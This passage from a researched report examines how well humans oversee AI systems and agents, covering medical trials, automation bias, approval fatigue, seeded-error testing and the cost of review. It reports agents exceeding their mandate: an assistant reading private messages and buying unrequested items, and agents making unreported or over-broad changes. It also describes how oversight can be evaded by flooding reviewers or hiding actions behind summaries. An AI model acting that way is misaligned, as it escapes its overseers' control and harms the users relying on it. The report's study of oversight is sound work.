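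Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI and when to trust themselves. Someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has no sound basis for overruling software that can. Although this is a hypothesis, the manufacturer should find out how many false invoices its clerk and the AI each catch separately before it has the clerk review the AI's checks.

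Most of these experiments predate today's generative AI, which writes text and code. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026) analyzed only experiments with generative AI. They covered 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first analysis.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

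Better AI hasn't changed the overall pattern. But the second figure in the 2026 column rests on only 171 of 1,955 comparisons, because most of the new experiments never tested the AI alone. The headline result of a typical study therefore shows that AI helped people, but not whether people working with AI did better than the AI alone.

In the new analysis, combinations of humans and AI beat people alone by a wide margin when the AI was stronger, but not when the humans were. The bird result may therefore be less typical than it seemed from the 2024 figures.

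In the first analysis, only three experiments had assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance, too few to draw a conclusion. In the second, combinations of people and AI that divided some of the work did better than those that didn't, whether the comparison was with people alone or with the better of the two working alone. The manufacturer would divide the work if its agent matched invoices to orders and its clerk phoned suppliers, instead of the clerk repeating the agent's matching. The researchers caution that experiments with divided work may differ in other ways, so the division may not be the cause.

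AI agents found the papers for the 2026 analysis and extracted the figures. The researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage and had an agent built on a different family of models check more. They acknowledge that the two families may make some of the same errors.

### Doctors who review AI output

Medicine offers closer evidence about professionals, since doctors are trained, have authority and know that mistakes matter. *AI Consilium* (2026), a test of AI second opinions on medical cases, summarises several randomised trials. In one, Goh and colleagues found that access to GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, didn't significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In a later trial by the same group, doctors with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care than doctors without it, but they took longer and didn't clearly do better than GPT-4 alone.

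A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues compared doctors who saw an AI's opinion first with doctors who gave their own opinion before seeing the AI's. Both groups made better diagnoses than doctors using conventional resources, but doctors working with AI didn't necessarily do better than the AI alone. The improvement over doctors without AI is still valuable to a hospital, especially if the law or its patients require a doctor to decide.

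Such trials show how doctors do with an AI that is usually right. Jabbour and colleagues instead gave clinicians written cases with systematically biased AI recommendations. The clinicians' diagnoses became less accurate, and visual explanations of the AI's reasoning didn't remove the effect. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), a dermatology study, found both the benefit and the harm named in its title. Average accuracy can therefore improve even when doctors catch few of the AI's errors, if its correct answers help more often than its wrong ones mislead.

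*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists diagnosed the same lung disease cases with and without an AI system. Accuracy improved with AI more often than it declined. 32 readings (0.6%) became less accurate with AI, including 12 (0.2% of all readings) that met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer.

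The 0.2% is a share of all the roughly 5,000 readings, including the many in which the AI was right, not the share of AI errors that the pathologists failed to catch. The 12 harmful adoptions would be about a quarter of the AI's errors if it had been wrong in 50 readings, but only about 2% if it had been wrong in 500. A company that reports how rarely its reviewers adopt the AI's errors should therefore also report how often the AI was wrong.

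Doctors can also fail by overruling an AI that is right. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which Agarwal and colleagues gave radiologists predictions from an AI tool that performed better than two-thirds of them. On average, the radiologists didn't improve, and they often overrode the tool when it was confident. Rejecting more of its predictions would not have made them better reviewers, and a manager who judges a clerk by how many payments the clerk blocks could likewise mistake frequent refusals for good reviewing.

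Even skilled reviewers can do worse with help from software. In an older study described by The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, 50 professionals read mammograms with and without software that marked suspicious areas. The six most skilled readers became significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used it. Six people are too few to support a general rule, but the result is a reason not to assume that a senior reviewer will catch the errors others miss.

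Expertise seems to help people who direct an AI agent. In a separate analysis of Claude Code sessions, Anthropic found that people who knew the subject of the work succeeded more often and recovered more easily from errors and misunderstandings. Knowing the subject mattered more than programming skill. This suggests it would help to have an accountant, and not only a programmer, supervise an agent that writes accounting software. But the analysis compares different people doing different work, and it doesn't measure how many of the agent's mistakes they noticed.

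### When there is no wrong answer to catch

All of these studies rely on a known right answer. Much expert work involves choices with more than one defensible answer, so a reviewer's decision on them can't be marked right or wrong. Researchers can still ask whether the expert made the choice or simply adopted the agent's.

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) reports a randomised trial of this with 50 professional analysts. According to KIberblick's German report *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the analysts spent about an hour using Claude Code to estimate whether an advisory programme had helped the farms in a fictional cooperative, then recommended whether to expand or end the programme.

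*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) describes analysts who had to make four decisions about method, such as whether to measure a farm's success by its crop per hectare or by its yield relative to operating costs. For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the AI agent would favour. The agent made an honest case for that option but had instructions to switch if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts didn't know about the coin flips.

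Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin found in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* that the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with about 50% if the agent had had no influence. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian news report, says that among analysts who had already stated a preference, 60% switched when the agent disagreed with them, compared with 6% when it agreed.

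The 86% isn't an error rate, because both options were reasonable and an analyst could accept a good argument without making a mistake. Anthropic also instructed the agents to favour one side, which ordinary agents may do less consistently. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 people had started, which is a weakness, but an effect this large is unlikely to depend on it.

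The trial undermines the idea that an expert's agreement amounts to a second opinion. When the analysts explained their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, some almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's. A company that asked its staff how much the AI had influenced them would have received misleading answers from many people who were trying to be honest.

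The analysts were more independent in their final recommendations. Mediafax reports that 54% recommended expansion when the agent favoured it, compared with 36% when the agent favoured the alternative. In the main statistical model, that difference could be due to chance. But the agent could still affect the recommendation through the earlier choices. In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips for the four decisions about method alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

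Working with the agent may also have prevented mistakes. Three of the 50 analysts who used it made serious methodological errors, compared with six of another 11 who chose to work without AI. However, the 11 had less experience on average, which could also explain the difference.

The influence on earlier choices is a problem for any company that puts its approval step at the end. The manufacturer's finance director might ask an agent which suppliers to drop and check every figure in the final list. But if the agent counted late deliveries regardless of their value, and an analyst accepted that method a week earlier, the list may contain no error for her to find. She would have to ask which other ways of counting were reasonable and whether they would produce a different list.

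## Why does human review fail, and what makes it better?

Psychologists were explaining why people supervise machines badly long before anyone had to approve an AI agent's commands. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examined the control rooms of industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Engineers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. By then the process is already behaving strangely, the operator's skills have faded, and they have little idea of what the plant has been doing. People who ran a plant by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, which someone who has only been watching doesn't have when the alarm sounds.

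A company installs a computer because it decides faster or better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that it decides correctly. Nobody can check each decision at the computer's speed, so the operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge called this kind of monitoring an "impossible task". The manufacturer's clerk has an easier job because he can check one invoice against one order. A programmer who approves an AI agent's commands all afternoon is closer to Bainbridge's operator.

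Mitchell and colleagues apply her argument to AI agents and conclude that overseeing them weakens the abilities that oversight requires. Their position paper draws on other people's research, and the evidence is much better for some of the causes it lists than for others.

### Accepting a wrong answer

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and medical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that measured automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

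| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the best group got fewer than half of the cases with wrong suggestions right. The researchers had invented the suggestions, and real screening software is wrong far less often than 12 times in 40, so the figures can't be used to predict how many mistakes a hospital would see.

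Part of the effect is probably anchoring, in which the first answer people see pulls their own towards it, whether it comes from a machine or a person. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, doctors received the same wrong advice from either an "AI" or a "human expert", and it harmed their accuracy about equally. Warning the clerk that software makes mistakes may do little good if a confidently stated figure is already on his screen.

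People can also be misled when the software doesn't flag anything. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors. Still, a company that puts warnings on suspicious invoices should expect its clerks to look less carefully at invoices without one.

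The harder an answer is to check, the more readily people accept it, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education. The article also describes a simulated diagnosis study of 223 healthcare professionals. Correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were without AI.

### Rare errors and constant requests

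Bainbridge noted, citing experiments published in 1950, that even a highly motivated person can pay attention to a display on which little happens for only about half an hour. Plants tried to keep operators alert by making them write down readings, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge concluded that an automatic alarm has to do the monitoring, though somebody then has to notice when the alarm is broken.

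A more accurate agent makes the problem worse. Suppose the clerk reviews 50 payments a day and one in 500 is wrong. He sees a bad one about every two weeks, and every approval he gives in between is correct.

Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Bainbridge warned of this about two years before a well-known example in 1985, when an engine on a China Airlines jet lost power. The autopilot corrected for the imbalance so well that the crew didn't grasp how serious it was, and when they switched the autopilot off, the plane rolled and dived steeply. An AI agent that works around a supplier's faulty order numbers without reporting them may leave the clerk equally unaware until one of its guesses is wrong. Bainbridge advised building automatic systems that fail obviously.

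Someone who approves an agent's actions has to catch rare errors among too many requests. This causes approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from approving many requests in a row. In Anthropic's test, people refused fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on. Many users respond to the fatigue by turning the requests off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the agent's actions went through on automatic approval, which some users choose to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.

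In 31 cases the prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide. For example, an agent may make a routine-looking request to run a setup script, with a prompt that shows only the script's name. A user who approves it also approves any code inside, including code that deletes files. Being rested and careful wouldn't help the user judge that prompt any better.

At other times, reviewers have too much information. Mitchell and colleagues point out that an agent produces reasoning, plans and tool calls faster than anyone can read them, so people take shortcuts. In one study they cite, experienced developers assumed that code was correct if it passed its automated tests.

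Attackers could exploit these weaknesses. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Google DeepMind researchers expect some attackers to deliberately flood a reviewer with requests, or to hide a harmful action behind a harmless-looking summary.

### Do reviewers lose the skills they need?

Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day were relying on former manual operators, and that the next generation would never learn their skills. The manufacturer has the same problem if it hires a clerk who has never matched an invoice by hand.

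The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that had introduced AI to mark suspicious growths on the screen. They compared only examinations done without the AI, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after.

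Nobody assigned patients to the two periods at random, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, urged caution for similar reasons in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025).

A larger Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of AI. The table shows the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

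| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group's results after AI differed significantly from those before it. Some of the inexperienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change. The experienced doctors didn't benefit from the AI and may never have depended on it.

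The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI in their other examinations, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once the AI is gone. That would be only partly reassuring for a company, because its reviewers, like the Polish doctors, are still using AI. They work with the agent every day and occasionally have to manage without it, often in an emergency.

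Mitchell and colleagues describe a further risk, which nobody has yet measured in practice. Developers often train AI systems on users' reactions. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, and developers count each approval as a success, training may favour confident, easily skimmed summaries that are even harder to review well. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle agents' permissions, also warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference.

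### When checking takes as long as doing the work

These causes all concern the limits of human attention and skill, so better working conditions should help. But *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) raises an objection that would apply even to a perfectly alert reviewer. The paper is about policing, where a human in the loop is a standard safeguard.

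Relins and Birks accept that human oversight can work for narrow AI, which does one defined task. A face-matching tool produces a score with a known error rate, and an officer adds information the tool lacks, such as that the suspect was in hospital that day. General-purpose AI, such as a large language model, does the officer's own analytical work. If it summarises 60 witness statements, the officer has to read them all to find out whether the summary leaves out something important. The AI then saves her very little time, but she can't vouch for the summary without doing that reading. Relins and Birks conclude that a police force can't have both the full savings of automation and real human judgment over the same work. They want forces to pause operational use of general-purpose AI until there is evidence of how it behaves in particular police tasks.

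Relins and Birks argue this but didn't measure how long checking takes. Their claim is also too strong for tasks in which an answer is easier to check than to produce. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, reviewed by Sánchez, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard two-reader system, and the reading workload fell by 44%. Sánchez suggests that AI may help in such tasks partly because a doctor can quickly inspect a marked spot on an image. But that AI is built for a narrow task, so the trial doesn't refute Relins and Birks's argument about summaries. A police force could require the AI to link every sentence of a summary to the statement it came from. The officer could then check the summary's contents fairly quickly, but still wouldn't see what it omits.

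A more promising reply is to have people review fewer, more important decisions. Officers would use most summaries unchecked, someone would audit a sample of them, and whoever decides whether to charge a suspect would read the original statements. The force would keep much of the saving and use people's time where a mistake matters most. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes the general case by comparing a system that sends its reviewer five actions a day with one that sends 500. A malicious action is more likely to get through the second system, even though it looks more cautious, because by the 300th request the reviewer is approving out of habit.

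Relins and Birks doubt that anyone can identify the important decisions in advance. The summary of a minor incident seems unimportant until a supervisor uses it to decide whether a child needs protection. This is a serious problem for any organisation whose main product is information, but less so for the manufacturer, which can put its reviewer at the one known point where money leaves. For documents, the safest rule is probably that anyone about to make a serious decision checks the originals, even if that loses some of the time saved.

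### Changing how people review

To prevent anchoring, the reviewer can record a view before seeing the AI's. The clerk would calculate what the company owes from the order and the delivery note, enter the amount, and only then see the agent's figure. The results so far are mixed. Doctors in the trial by Everett and colleagues did better with AI whether they saw its answer before or after giving their own, and many of Anthropic's analysts adopted the agent's view even after stating a different preference. People can still be swayed after recording an answer, but the record shows what they thought beforehand. Because the clerk has to do the sum himself, the method suits a few large payments better than hundreds of small ones.

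**Giving reasons.** Mitchell and colleagues propose asking reviewers at important moments what assumption their approval depends on, or what evidence would change their mind. They don't report testing such questions with AI agents. Reviewers could come to answer as mechanically as Bainbridge's operators wrote down readings, or repeat the agent's arguments, as Anthropic's analysts often did. It would be better to ask for a fact that the agent's summary doesn't contain, such as who signed for the goods.

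**Reviewing plans.** Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single commands. The *Singapore Consensus* lists plan review among the newer forms of oversight, along with letting people change a proposed action. Amazon's service for building agents, for instance, can let a person adjust the details of an action before the agent takes it. But an agent may not follow its plan. According to Mitchell and colleagues, some experienced developers assume the agent will do what its plan says. Software should therefore halt any agent that departs from what the reviewer approved.

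**Fewer requests.** One experiment gives reason for caution about reducing the number of requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of emails, travel and errands. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The first group was asked to approve each action. The second saw only the actions an AI model passed on to them. The third wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

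| Group | Requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Unrequested actions approved when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 18.0 | 60% | 40% |
| AI model chose what to ask | 10.0 | 54% | 46% |
| Wrote their own rules | 10.9 | 40% | 67% |

People who wrote rules had fewer requests to answer and blocked less. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. The session took about 11 minutes, so it couldn't show what fewer requests would do for someone at the end of a long day. Yan also recruited some of the rule-writing group later than the others, which weakens the comparison. Even so, cutting the number of requests didn't by itself make people more careful. The "never" rules blocked every action they covered without needing anyone's attention. If the manufacturer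 already knows that its agent should never pay a new supplier, it should forbid this outright instead of asking the clerk each time.

**Breaks and rotation.** The half-hour limit on watching suggests that reviewers should work in short shifts. Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, moving people between tasks and sharing long jobs among several reviewers, but they cite no trial of rotation with people who oversee AI agents. After each handover, the new reviewer also needs time to learn what has been happening. This is a much bigger problem when an agent is halfway through moving a company's records to a new system than when it is processing separate invoices.

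**Practice without AI.** Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practice on a simulator if that wasn't possible. The manufacturer could hold back 20 random invoices a week for the clerk to process alone. He would keep his skills, and the company would learn how his results compare with the agent's. Bainbridge observed that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice with real faults.

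Teaching people about AI is not a substitute for this. In one trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course worked through cases with an AI's suggestions. Those whose suggestions included deliberate errors reasoned less accurately. The trial included no untrained doctors, so it can't show whether they would have done even worse.

An AI's explanation of its reasoning helps reviewers find mistakes only under two conditions, according to a Stanford analysis cited by Spatola (2026) in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*. Following the explanation has to be easier than doing the task unaided, and reviewers need a reason to care whether the answer is right. A link from a figure the AI reports to the right line of the purchase order meets the first condition, but three paragraphs on why a payment seems sound probably don't.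 Explanations can even increase trust in wrong answers. Spatola also reports from his own research that people who got direct answers from an AI came to rely on it more, and later missed even obvious errors.

Telling reviewers where to look may work better than giving them explanations. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training assessed six cases using advice from ChatGPT, which contained serious planted errors in three cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each case, based on three other AI models' ratings of the advice. Their reasoning scored 7.6 percentage points higher than that of the doctors who saw only the advice (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the benefit could be small. The light may also well be green when all the models make the same mistake.

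### Planting errors to measure reviewers

To find out whether any of these changes help its own reviewers, a company can plant known mistakes in their ordinary work, a method called seeded-error testing. Airport security has used it for years. Software adds the image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag, records whether the screener raises the alarm, and then tells the screener it was a test.

The manufacturer could do the same with invoices:

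1. Someone outside the accounts department writes 50 false invoices based on real frauds and mistakes, such as altered bank details or goods that never arrived.
2. Software adds about one a day to the clerk's queue for ten weeks.
3. The payment system blocks all of them, whatever the clerk decides.
4. After each decision, the clerk learns that the invoice was a test.

Bainbridge opposed a related idea, making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because she expected them to stop trusting it. The manufacturer can reduce this risk by telling the clerk in advance that there will be tests and identifying each one afterwards, so that he doesn't blame the agent for them.

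Suppose he catches 40 of the 50. His measured catch rate is 80%, but another 50 invoices might have given a somewhat different result. A common formula for the 95% interval, known as the Wilson interval, is:

*(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)*

Here *p* is the measured rate (0.80), *n* is the number of tests (50) and *z* is 1.96, the standard value for 95%. The result is 0.779 ± 0.109, or about 67% to 89%. Ranges calculated this way contain the true rate about 95% of the time.

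The finance director can conclude that the clerk's review is more than nominal, because he catches well over half of these errors. He probably also misses at least one in ten, so the payments that could do the most damage need another check. She can't tell whether he meets a target of 85%, because that figure lies inside the range. She also can't conclude that a colleague who caught 44 is better, since chance could easily produce a gap of four. If the clerk had caught 160 of 200, the range would narrow to about 74% to 85%.

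The clerk may also be worse at catching some kinds of error than others, which the total doesn't show. For example, the clerk might have caught 24 of 25 test invoices with altered bank details but only 16 of 25 that duplicated earlier invoices. A gap that large is unlikely to be chance, and it would be simple to fix because software finds duplicates easily.

The company can use the catch rate to estimate how many false invoices the clerk missed, which its own records can't show. Suppose he stopped eight genuine false invoices in the same ten weeks. If he catches 80%, there were probably about ten, and two got through. Using the ends of the catch rate's range gives between one and four missed invoices, and the true uncertainty is wider because eight is a small number.

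This estimate assumes that real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones. They may well be harder, since whoever wrote the tests could include only the tricks they knew. The clerk is also likely to be more alert when he sees a false invoice every day instead of every two weeks. The 80% is therefore probably too high for weeks without tests, which is a good reason to run the tests permanently. The company should also count the valid invoices he rejects.

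Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a measure loses its value once people start working towards it. If the clerk's pay depended on his score, he might learn to recognise the test invoices and stop looking for anything else. They suggest responding to a missed test with a break, a change of task or more training.

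## What does human review cost in speed, and what does it add to security?

Suppose the manufacturer goes from one invoice agent to 50 agents doing different jobs, each making 20 tool calls an hour, for a total of 1,000 calls an hour. If people review 10% of these calls and each review takes two minutes, they have 200 minutes of work every hour, enough to occupy 3.3 people continuously. Reviewing every call would occupy 33. These numbers are only an illustration, and a company can substitute its own.

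Three reviewers clear 90 requests an hour while 100 arrive, so they fall behind. If the agents do other work while they wait, 80 requests are left over at the end of an eight-hour day. If the agents stop until their requests are reviewed, the whole operation slows to the reviewers' pace.

With four reviewers, the average request waits about two minutes before anyone opens it, according to the standard formula for queues with random arrivals. A fifth reviewer cuts the wait to about 24 seconds, but the five are then idle for a third of their time, which the company still pays for. If the agents also run at night and at weekends, reviewing takes 560 hours a week, or about 19 people reviewing for 30 hours each.

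### When a check is worth its cost

If a reviewer costs the company €60 an hour, a two-minute check costs €2. On average, the check pays for itself when

*chance of harm × catch rate × loss > cost of the check*

The left side is the average loss that one check prevents. Dividing the cost of a check by the chance of harm and the catch rate gives the break-even loss, which is the least a harmful action must cost the company for checking to be worthwhile.

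Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful. Checking 10,000 actions costs €20,000. A reviewer who catches 80% of harmful actions stops an average of 0.8 per 10,000 checked, so the company pays €25,000 for each one stopped. The table compares that reviewer, whose catch rate is hypothetical, with the testers in Anthropic's experiment.

| Who checks | Share of harmful actions that the person stops | Break-even loss |
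|---|---|---|
| A careful reviewer, with no other check | 80% | €25,000 |
| A reviewer who does as well as Anthropic's testers | 13.6% | About €147,000 |
| The same reviewer, after an automated check | 0.57% (6 in 1,053) | About €3.5 million |

The last figure is so high because the automated check has already stopped most of the harmful actions, so the person adds only the few catches that the software missed. The estimate is based on only six catches, so allowing for chance, the break-even loss could be anywhere from about €1.6 million to almost €10 million. It also applies only to people who click through one request after another, so it is of little use for judging a clerk who phones the supplier.

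The simple rule leaves out two costs. People and agents lose time while a request waits, and reviewers sometimes block actions that were fine. A fuller version is:

*chance of harm × catch rate × loss > cost of the check + cost of the delay + (share wrongly blocked × cost of each wrong block)*

Suppose each delay costs €1 in lost work, and reviewers wrongly block 2% of harmless actions at a cost of €50 each, which adds another €1 per action. Each check then costs €4 instead of €2, and every break-even loss in the table doubles. The delay costs almost nothing for an invoice that isn't due for a month, but it could easily cost more than the check itself if a programmer stops working until someone answers.

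The chance of harm is the easiest part of the rule for a company to change, because it can choose which cases it sends to people. If one in 100 requests to change a supplier's bank details is fraudulent and a ten-minute phone call catches 80% of the frauds, a call costing €10 breaks even at a loss of only €1,250 per fraud. This is a good reason for the manufacturer to have a person handle every such request, as its decision table requires.

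The finance director can also use the rule in reverse to test her payment limits. For an unrecoverable €6,000 payment, a €2 check with an 80% catch rate saves more than it costs if more than one such payment in 2,400 is false. For a €500 payment, more than one in 200 would have to be false. She probably doesn't know the exact rate, but she may well know whether it is closer to one in 100 or one in 100,000, which is often enough to decide.

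Making reviewers work faster is a less reliable way to save money. Cutting review time from two minutes to one per request lowers the break-even loss only if reviewers still catch more than half of what they caught before.

The rule relies on averages, which is a weakness when a single loss could bankrupt the company. A director may sensibly pay for checks that fail this test, for the same reason she buys fire insurance. The rule also does not cover reviews required by law, or those a company carries out because it thinks a rejected job applicant deserves a person's attention.

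### How much faster do people work without approvals?

Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans submit about 25% more pull requests, which are sets of code changes proposed for a project. These users had chosen auto mode, and people who already ran several agents at once were probably more likely to choose it, so they might have produced more without it. Anthropic also counts only the number of pull requests, so the extra ones could be smaller or worse than the rest.

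Some of the customers Anthropic describes have moved human review to after the agent finishes its work. At Adobe, one team keeps prices and promotions correct on web pages for more than 90 countries. Its agent builds and checks the pages in auto mode, and engineers review the finished changes. At Nuro, a self-driving technology company, research agents work overnight and have pull requests ready for review by morning. One review per job takes far less time than one per action, and the reviewer sees the result as a whole. An engineer at Adobe can still catch a wrong price before it reaches the website, but a later review can't undo actions the agent has already taken, such as deleting a file.

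*How Employment is Changing at Anthropic*, a study the company published in October 2026, gives the most detailed account of what happens when agents do much of the work. It draws on internal records, surveys and 17 interviews with Anthropic's own staff. The agents' working hours passed those of the staff in March, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. By August, agents that employees directed were working about six hours for every human hour, and 19 in the research departments.

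Managing those agents has become a job in itself. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that the share of interactive sessions spent on setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. In an April survey reported in Infobae's *Anthropic redujo a la mitad la contratación de empleados jóvenes* (2026), 20% of staff said their work had shifted from doing tasks to "managing Claudes".

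The study also found that agents spend about 80% of interactive session time waiting for a person. This figure doesn't show how much delay approvals cause, because it may also include time spent waiting for new instructions, answers or feedback. An idle agent also costs very little compared with an idle employee, so the waiting matters only when it holds up something the company needs.

Reading is harder to speed up. Press accounts of the study differ on how long a non-technical employee would need to read everything their agents produce. The business magazine Inc. Russia puts it at half of working time, while Infobae puts it at more than half a day a week. Even the lower figure is at least a tenth of the working week, not counting time spent on corrections.

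Some of the checking seems to have moved into meetings. Anthropic employees spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, and technical staff who don't manage anyone spent 16% more. Infobae reports that Anthropic linked the increase to the need to meet in person to confirm decisions that one employee used to make alone. Inc. Russia points out that part of the increase comes from the company's rapid growth. A manufacturer that measured only the minutes its staff spend on approval prompts would miss this extra meeting time.

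Even so, the number of code changes that each engineer saved to a project rose to about 5.1 times its earlier level between December 2025 and May 2026. Invoices processed per accounts payable employee rose to only 1.4 times the earlier level, which is probably the better guide for the manufacturer. The researchers also compared 192 engineers who had adopted coding agents with 74 who hadn't, and found that the adopters' output of code increased sharply. They didn't assign the engineers to these groups at random, and they caution that more code isn't necessarily better code, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*. Anthropic makes the agents and was preparing to go public, so it had a reason to publish good results.

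A company that hires few beginners could run short of experienced reviewers in ten years. Bainbridge feared a similar shortage in automated plants. At Anthropic, junior employees fell from 27% of new technical hires to 9%.

### When people avoid the checks

All these calculations assume that people use the checks they are given, but many don't. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have at some point either switched them off or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. In mid-2026, the share of command-line users who had written their own rules to let commands through was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A rule that looks limited, such as one allowing only Python programs, can still let the agent run almost anything.

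Some of those sessions may have run in isolated test environments, where switching off the checks does little harm. But suppose the manufacturer's reviewers catch 80% of harmful actions in the sessions they review, and a quarter of all harmful actions happen in sessions that nobody reviews. The company then catches 60% overall. A less demanding check that caught 70%, and that everyone left on, would protect it better.

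At the payroll company Gusto, constant approval requests were pushing engineers towards bypassing the permission checks entirely, so the company adopted auto mode. Auto mode's classifier has since blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful, though the figure doesn't show how many of the blocked actions were dangerous.

Employees also work around whole systems of governance. Akira Bell, who runs IT and IT security at the research company Mathematica, said at a conference covered in TechTarget's *Who owns AI's decisions?* that her colleagues saw governance as an obstacle and that their workarounds kept her up at night. Mathematica stopped using the word "governance" internally and presented the work as helping people to use AI. Bell said the change avoided the negative associations, but she gave no figures on whether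 the workarounds stopped. Renaming governance wouldn't by itself help an employee who still has to wait three weeks for permission.

The worst workaround for a company is using an AI tool that the company doesn't know about. Suppose the clerk finds the approved system too slow and pastes invoices into a chatbot on his own phone. The manufacturer has no limits on the chatbot and no log of what it did, and a company it has no contract with now has its suppliers' bank details. It is hard to know how common this is, because employees have good reason not to report that they broke the rules.

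Microsoft's *Beware of double agents* (2025) recommends giving employees approved spaces to experiment safely, along with training and clearer policies. This addresses the reason people use unapproved tools, which a ban alone does not. The manufacturer could also treat each workaround as a complaint about a particular check. If half of its programmers switch off the same prompt, it should find out whether that prompt has ever prevented a problem.

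### What approval can and can't prevent

Human approval is least useful against excessive permissions. Suppose someone sets up the invoice agent with the finance director's login because that is quicker than creating a new one. The clerk still approves each payment over €2,000 and sees nothing unusual. But the agent can also read salaries and delete supplier records, possibly without ever asking for his approval.

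Darapaneni and colleagues distinguish access control from action control. Access control determines what data a system can reach. Action control determines, at the moment of action, what the system may infer, which tools it may use and what it may do with them. An approval gate is a form of action control, so it doesn't reduce the agent's access to data.

Reviewing logs afterwards doesn't solve this either. An executive at the network equipment company Extreme Networks gives a hypothetical example in TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI*. At four in the morning, an agent fixes a network fault and makes three other changes, all broader than anyone intended. No rule requires it to flag them. The next day, an employee looks at the logs, sees that the fault is gone and moves on.

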